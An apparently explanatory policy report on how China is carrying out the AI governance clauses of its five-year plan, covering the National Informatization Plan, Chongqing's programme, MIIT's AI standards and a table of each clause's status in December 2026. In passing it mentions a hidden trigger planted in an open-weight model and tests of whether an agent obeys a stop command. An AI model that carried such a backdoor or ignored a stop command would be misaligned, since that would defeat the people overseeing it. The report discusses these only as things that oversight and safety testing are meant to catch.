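China's main AI rules were not in the 14th plan, which had nothing on filing algorithms, labelling AI-generated content or testing chatbots. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the standards committee TC260 issued a practice guide on labelling in August 2023, and binding rules came into force two years later. The Cybersecurity Law's AI article came about faster. According to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025), the first draft of the amendment, in September 2025, did not mention AI. Drafters added the article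 after suggestions from lawmakers and the public, and the legislature adopted it on 28 October.

On this evidence, a five-year plan is a fairly good guide to whether bills that ministries have already drafted will be adopted, but it is much less reliable for other measures. The proposed rewrite of the Internet Information Services Measures is therefore more likely to be adopted than rules on who is responsible for AI's outputs, which the government has only promised to explore. China could still introduce binding tests for severe risks before 2030, even though the plan doesn't mention them.

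### The National Informatization Plan

Under Chapter 62, regions and departments are to make arrangements that are "practical, assessable, and detailed". Any responsible body or deadline for the AI clauses should appear in these follow-up documents. Regions and departments are also supposed to issue as few of them as possible, so AI safety is more likely to get a few paragraphs in a broader plan than a plan of its own.

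The most important candidate is the National Informatization Plan, published on 23 October 2026. "Informatization" is the official term for spreading digital technology through the economy and government. The official summary, which Xinhua carried, lists ten tasks. Three aim to build up infrastructure, innovation and industry. Five concern the use of technology in governance, public services, the green transition, regional development and dealings with other countries. Most AI governance presumably falls under the last two, security safeguards and "regulations and standards".

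The summary's goals for 2030 include a network that covers land, sea, air and space, a national blockchain network, and the start of commercial 6G "at an appropriate time". Its safety goals for that year are "solid" cybersecurity and a more complete system of laws and standards. Neither safety goal has a number or a deadline before 2030. Seven boxes list projects and campaigns on infrastructure, technology, industry, the "smart society", regional cooperation, Chinese companies abroad and cross-border data. None of the boxes is devoted to security, and the summary does not use the term "artificial intelligence".

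AI does appear in a passage of the plan that Beijing News reported the same day. The passage calls for legislation and judicial interpretations on AI, and for more regulations to govern new technologies, new applications and new forms of business. That is close to the opening sentence of Chapter 14, Section 2. It also calls for fuller sets of regulations on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It sets no dates for these measures.

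The Informatization Plan is clearer about who is in charge than the emergency system, which still has no single body clearly responsible. The Party's cyberspace commission coordinates the work overall. Its office, the CAC, coordinates among ministries and between Beijing and the provinces, and organises the monitoring and evaluation of results. The drawback is that the CAC will be assessing progress on rules that it largely writes and enforces itself.

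The CAC could publish its findings in its National Information Development Report. SESEC's *CAC Experts* describes the report for 2024, released in July 2025, in which the CAC reviewed the year's progress, highlighted breakthroughs in semiconductors, operating systems and large AI models, and set priorities for the next year. A future edition could also include the number of models that failed a safety assessment.

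### Other national and local plans

Other follow-up plans also set numerical targets for growth but describe safety goals only in qualitative terms. In August 2026 the CAC issued a five-year plan for companies that work mainly in informatization and cybersecurity. It contains 21 measures, according to MLex's *China's five-year internet-tech plan targets AI chips, cutthroat competition* (2026). The CAC wants these companies to develop AI chips, better foundation models and agents, and it will supervise algorithms and data risks more tightly.

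The thematic plan for the information and communications industry aims for "practical" network and data security capabilities by 2030. Its table of indicators lists revenue, which is supposed to grow from 3.8 trillion to 4.1 trillion yuan, and also covers investment, research spending and the energy efficiency of new data centres.

Chongqing's planning commission went further and gave AI safety a whole chapter in its consultation draft, with sections on legal norms, risk prevention along the whole chain, technical foundations and cooperation between different groups. It took up about four pages, compared with about fifteen for uses of AI. The city's final programme, issued on 31 July 2026, sets a goal of having a "basically" complete safety governance and regulatory system by 2030, alongside a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the "intelligent economy".

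Officials can call nearly anything "basically complete." Chongqing's two numerical safety indicators are more useful because in 2030 someone could at least ask the city for the figures.

### Nearly 200 standards

On 26 August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that China had produced nearly 200 "key" AI standards, the closest thing to a national progress figure. Xinhua's report says China has "formulated" them, while the Chinese wording in a report by Qianlong, a Beijing news site, means "successfully developed", which could include standards not yet in force.

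Neither report states how many of the standards concern safety or how many are mandatory, so readers can learn little about Chapter 14 from the total. A standard for connecting factory robots counts as much as one for testing whether an agent obeys a stop command. Some of China's AI standards are mandatory, such as a 2025 national standard on labeling AI-generated content, but others, such as the filing standard for chatbots, are only recommended. If MIIT published a list with the standards' numbers, which show whether a national standard is mandatory, readers could quickly sort most of them.

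Xin's plans for the coming years were more informative than the total. MIIT intends to monitor AI safety risks, share information about them, and notify those concerned so they can respond. It also wants a well-run database of security vulnerabilities in AI products, and more research on detecting deepfakes, protecting models from attack, and "value alignment" (making models behave in line with human values).

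The vulnerability database could fill part of a gap by giving researchers an obvious place to report problems such as a hidden trigger in a popular open-weight model. MIIT could then warn the companies that use the model. That depends on whether the database accepts flaws in a model's behaviour as well as ordinary software bugs, and on whether anyone has a duty to act on an entry. Xin addressed neither point in the remarks that Qianlong reports.

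### Where each clause stood in December 2026

The table lists the clauses in the order they appear in the plan. The last column gives evidence that would show progress in results, which a new document alone would not show.

| Clause in Chapter 14, Section 2 | Main instruments | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that would show progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and tiered management of technology | National standards; TC260's governance framework | Nearly 200 standards developed; grading of risks is voluntary | A list showing which standards are mandatory; a rule that defines the tiers |
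| AI laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines | Comprehensive AI law; ethics review measures | No official draft of the law made public; ethics measures in force since March | A bill before the Standing Committee; numbers of projects that committees refused or changed |
| Algorithm registration, transparency, security assessment | CAC rules of 2022–2025; revised Internet Information Services Measures | Rules in force, with 1,245 generative AI services filed by 31 October; revision published in draft | Numbers of failed applications; test results for each model |
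| Rights in AI output; responsibilities of developers, operators and users | Intellectual property plan; judicial interpretations | Promised; courts decide case by case | A published interpretation or law that assigns liability |
| Lifecycle risk management | TC260's framework; standards for agents | Voluntary guidance | A duty to test before release, with outside checks |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | TC260's emergency guidelines; cybersecurity incident rules; MIIT's monitoring and vulnerability database | Parts exist; no clear lead agency | A named lead agency; reports on drills and incidents |
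| Supervision of platform companies | Rules on recommendation algorithms; trial "negative list" | Rules in force; list issued in January | Independent audits of pay, prices and how platforms assign orders |
| Crackdown on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches | Existing laws; CAC campaigns | Two-phase campaign in 2026 | Regular surveys of victims; separate figures for each offence |

The government could easily publish some of this evidence. The CAC must know how many filing applications it has turned down, and ethics committees already report on their work every year. Publishing such totals would not reveal any company's secrets. It might embarrass officials who have promised quick approvals, which may be why the existing notices list only successful applications.

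The row on monitoring and emergencies is the one to watch most closely because it has the most powerful backer, Xi. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that warns of AI catastrophe, quotes his speech at the World AI Conference in July. In the speech, he repeated his 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Repeating the call keeps ministries under pressure, but it also suggests that he doesn't think the system is in place yet.

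Much of the work to carry out the provisions is in cybersecurity, where the duties are firmest. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* says that around the time of the 2025 amendments, regulators clarified companies' duty to report incidents affecting infrastructure in China. If the CAC published the number of reports that involved AI, even without naming the companies, outsiders could begin to see which failures were common.

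Because Chinese companies publish the weights of many strong models, any laboratory can check their safety without depending on the government. It can run the same tests on each new release to see whether getting help with a cyberattack or a weapon has become harder. Concordia AI's risk monitor already does something like this, but its tests changed in 2026. Repeating a fixed set of tests every year until 2030 would probably show more than either official evaluation about whether Chinese models are getting safer. It would not cover models that companies keep to themselves, which may be the most capable ones.
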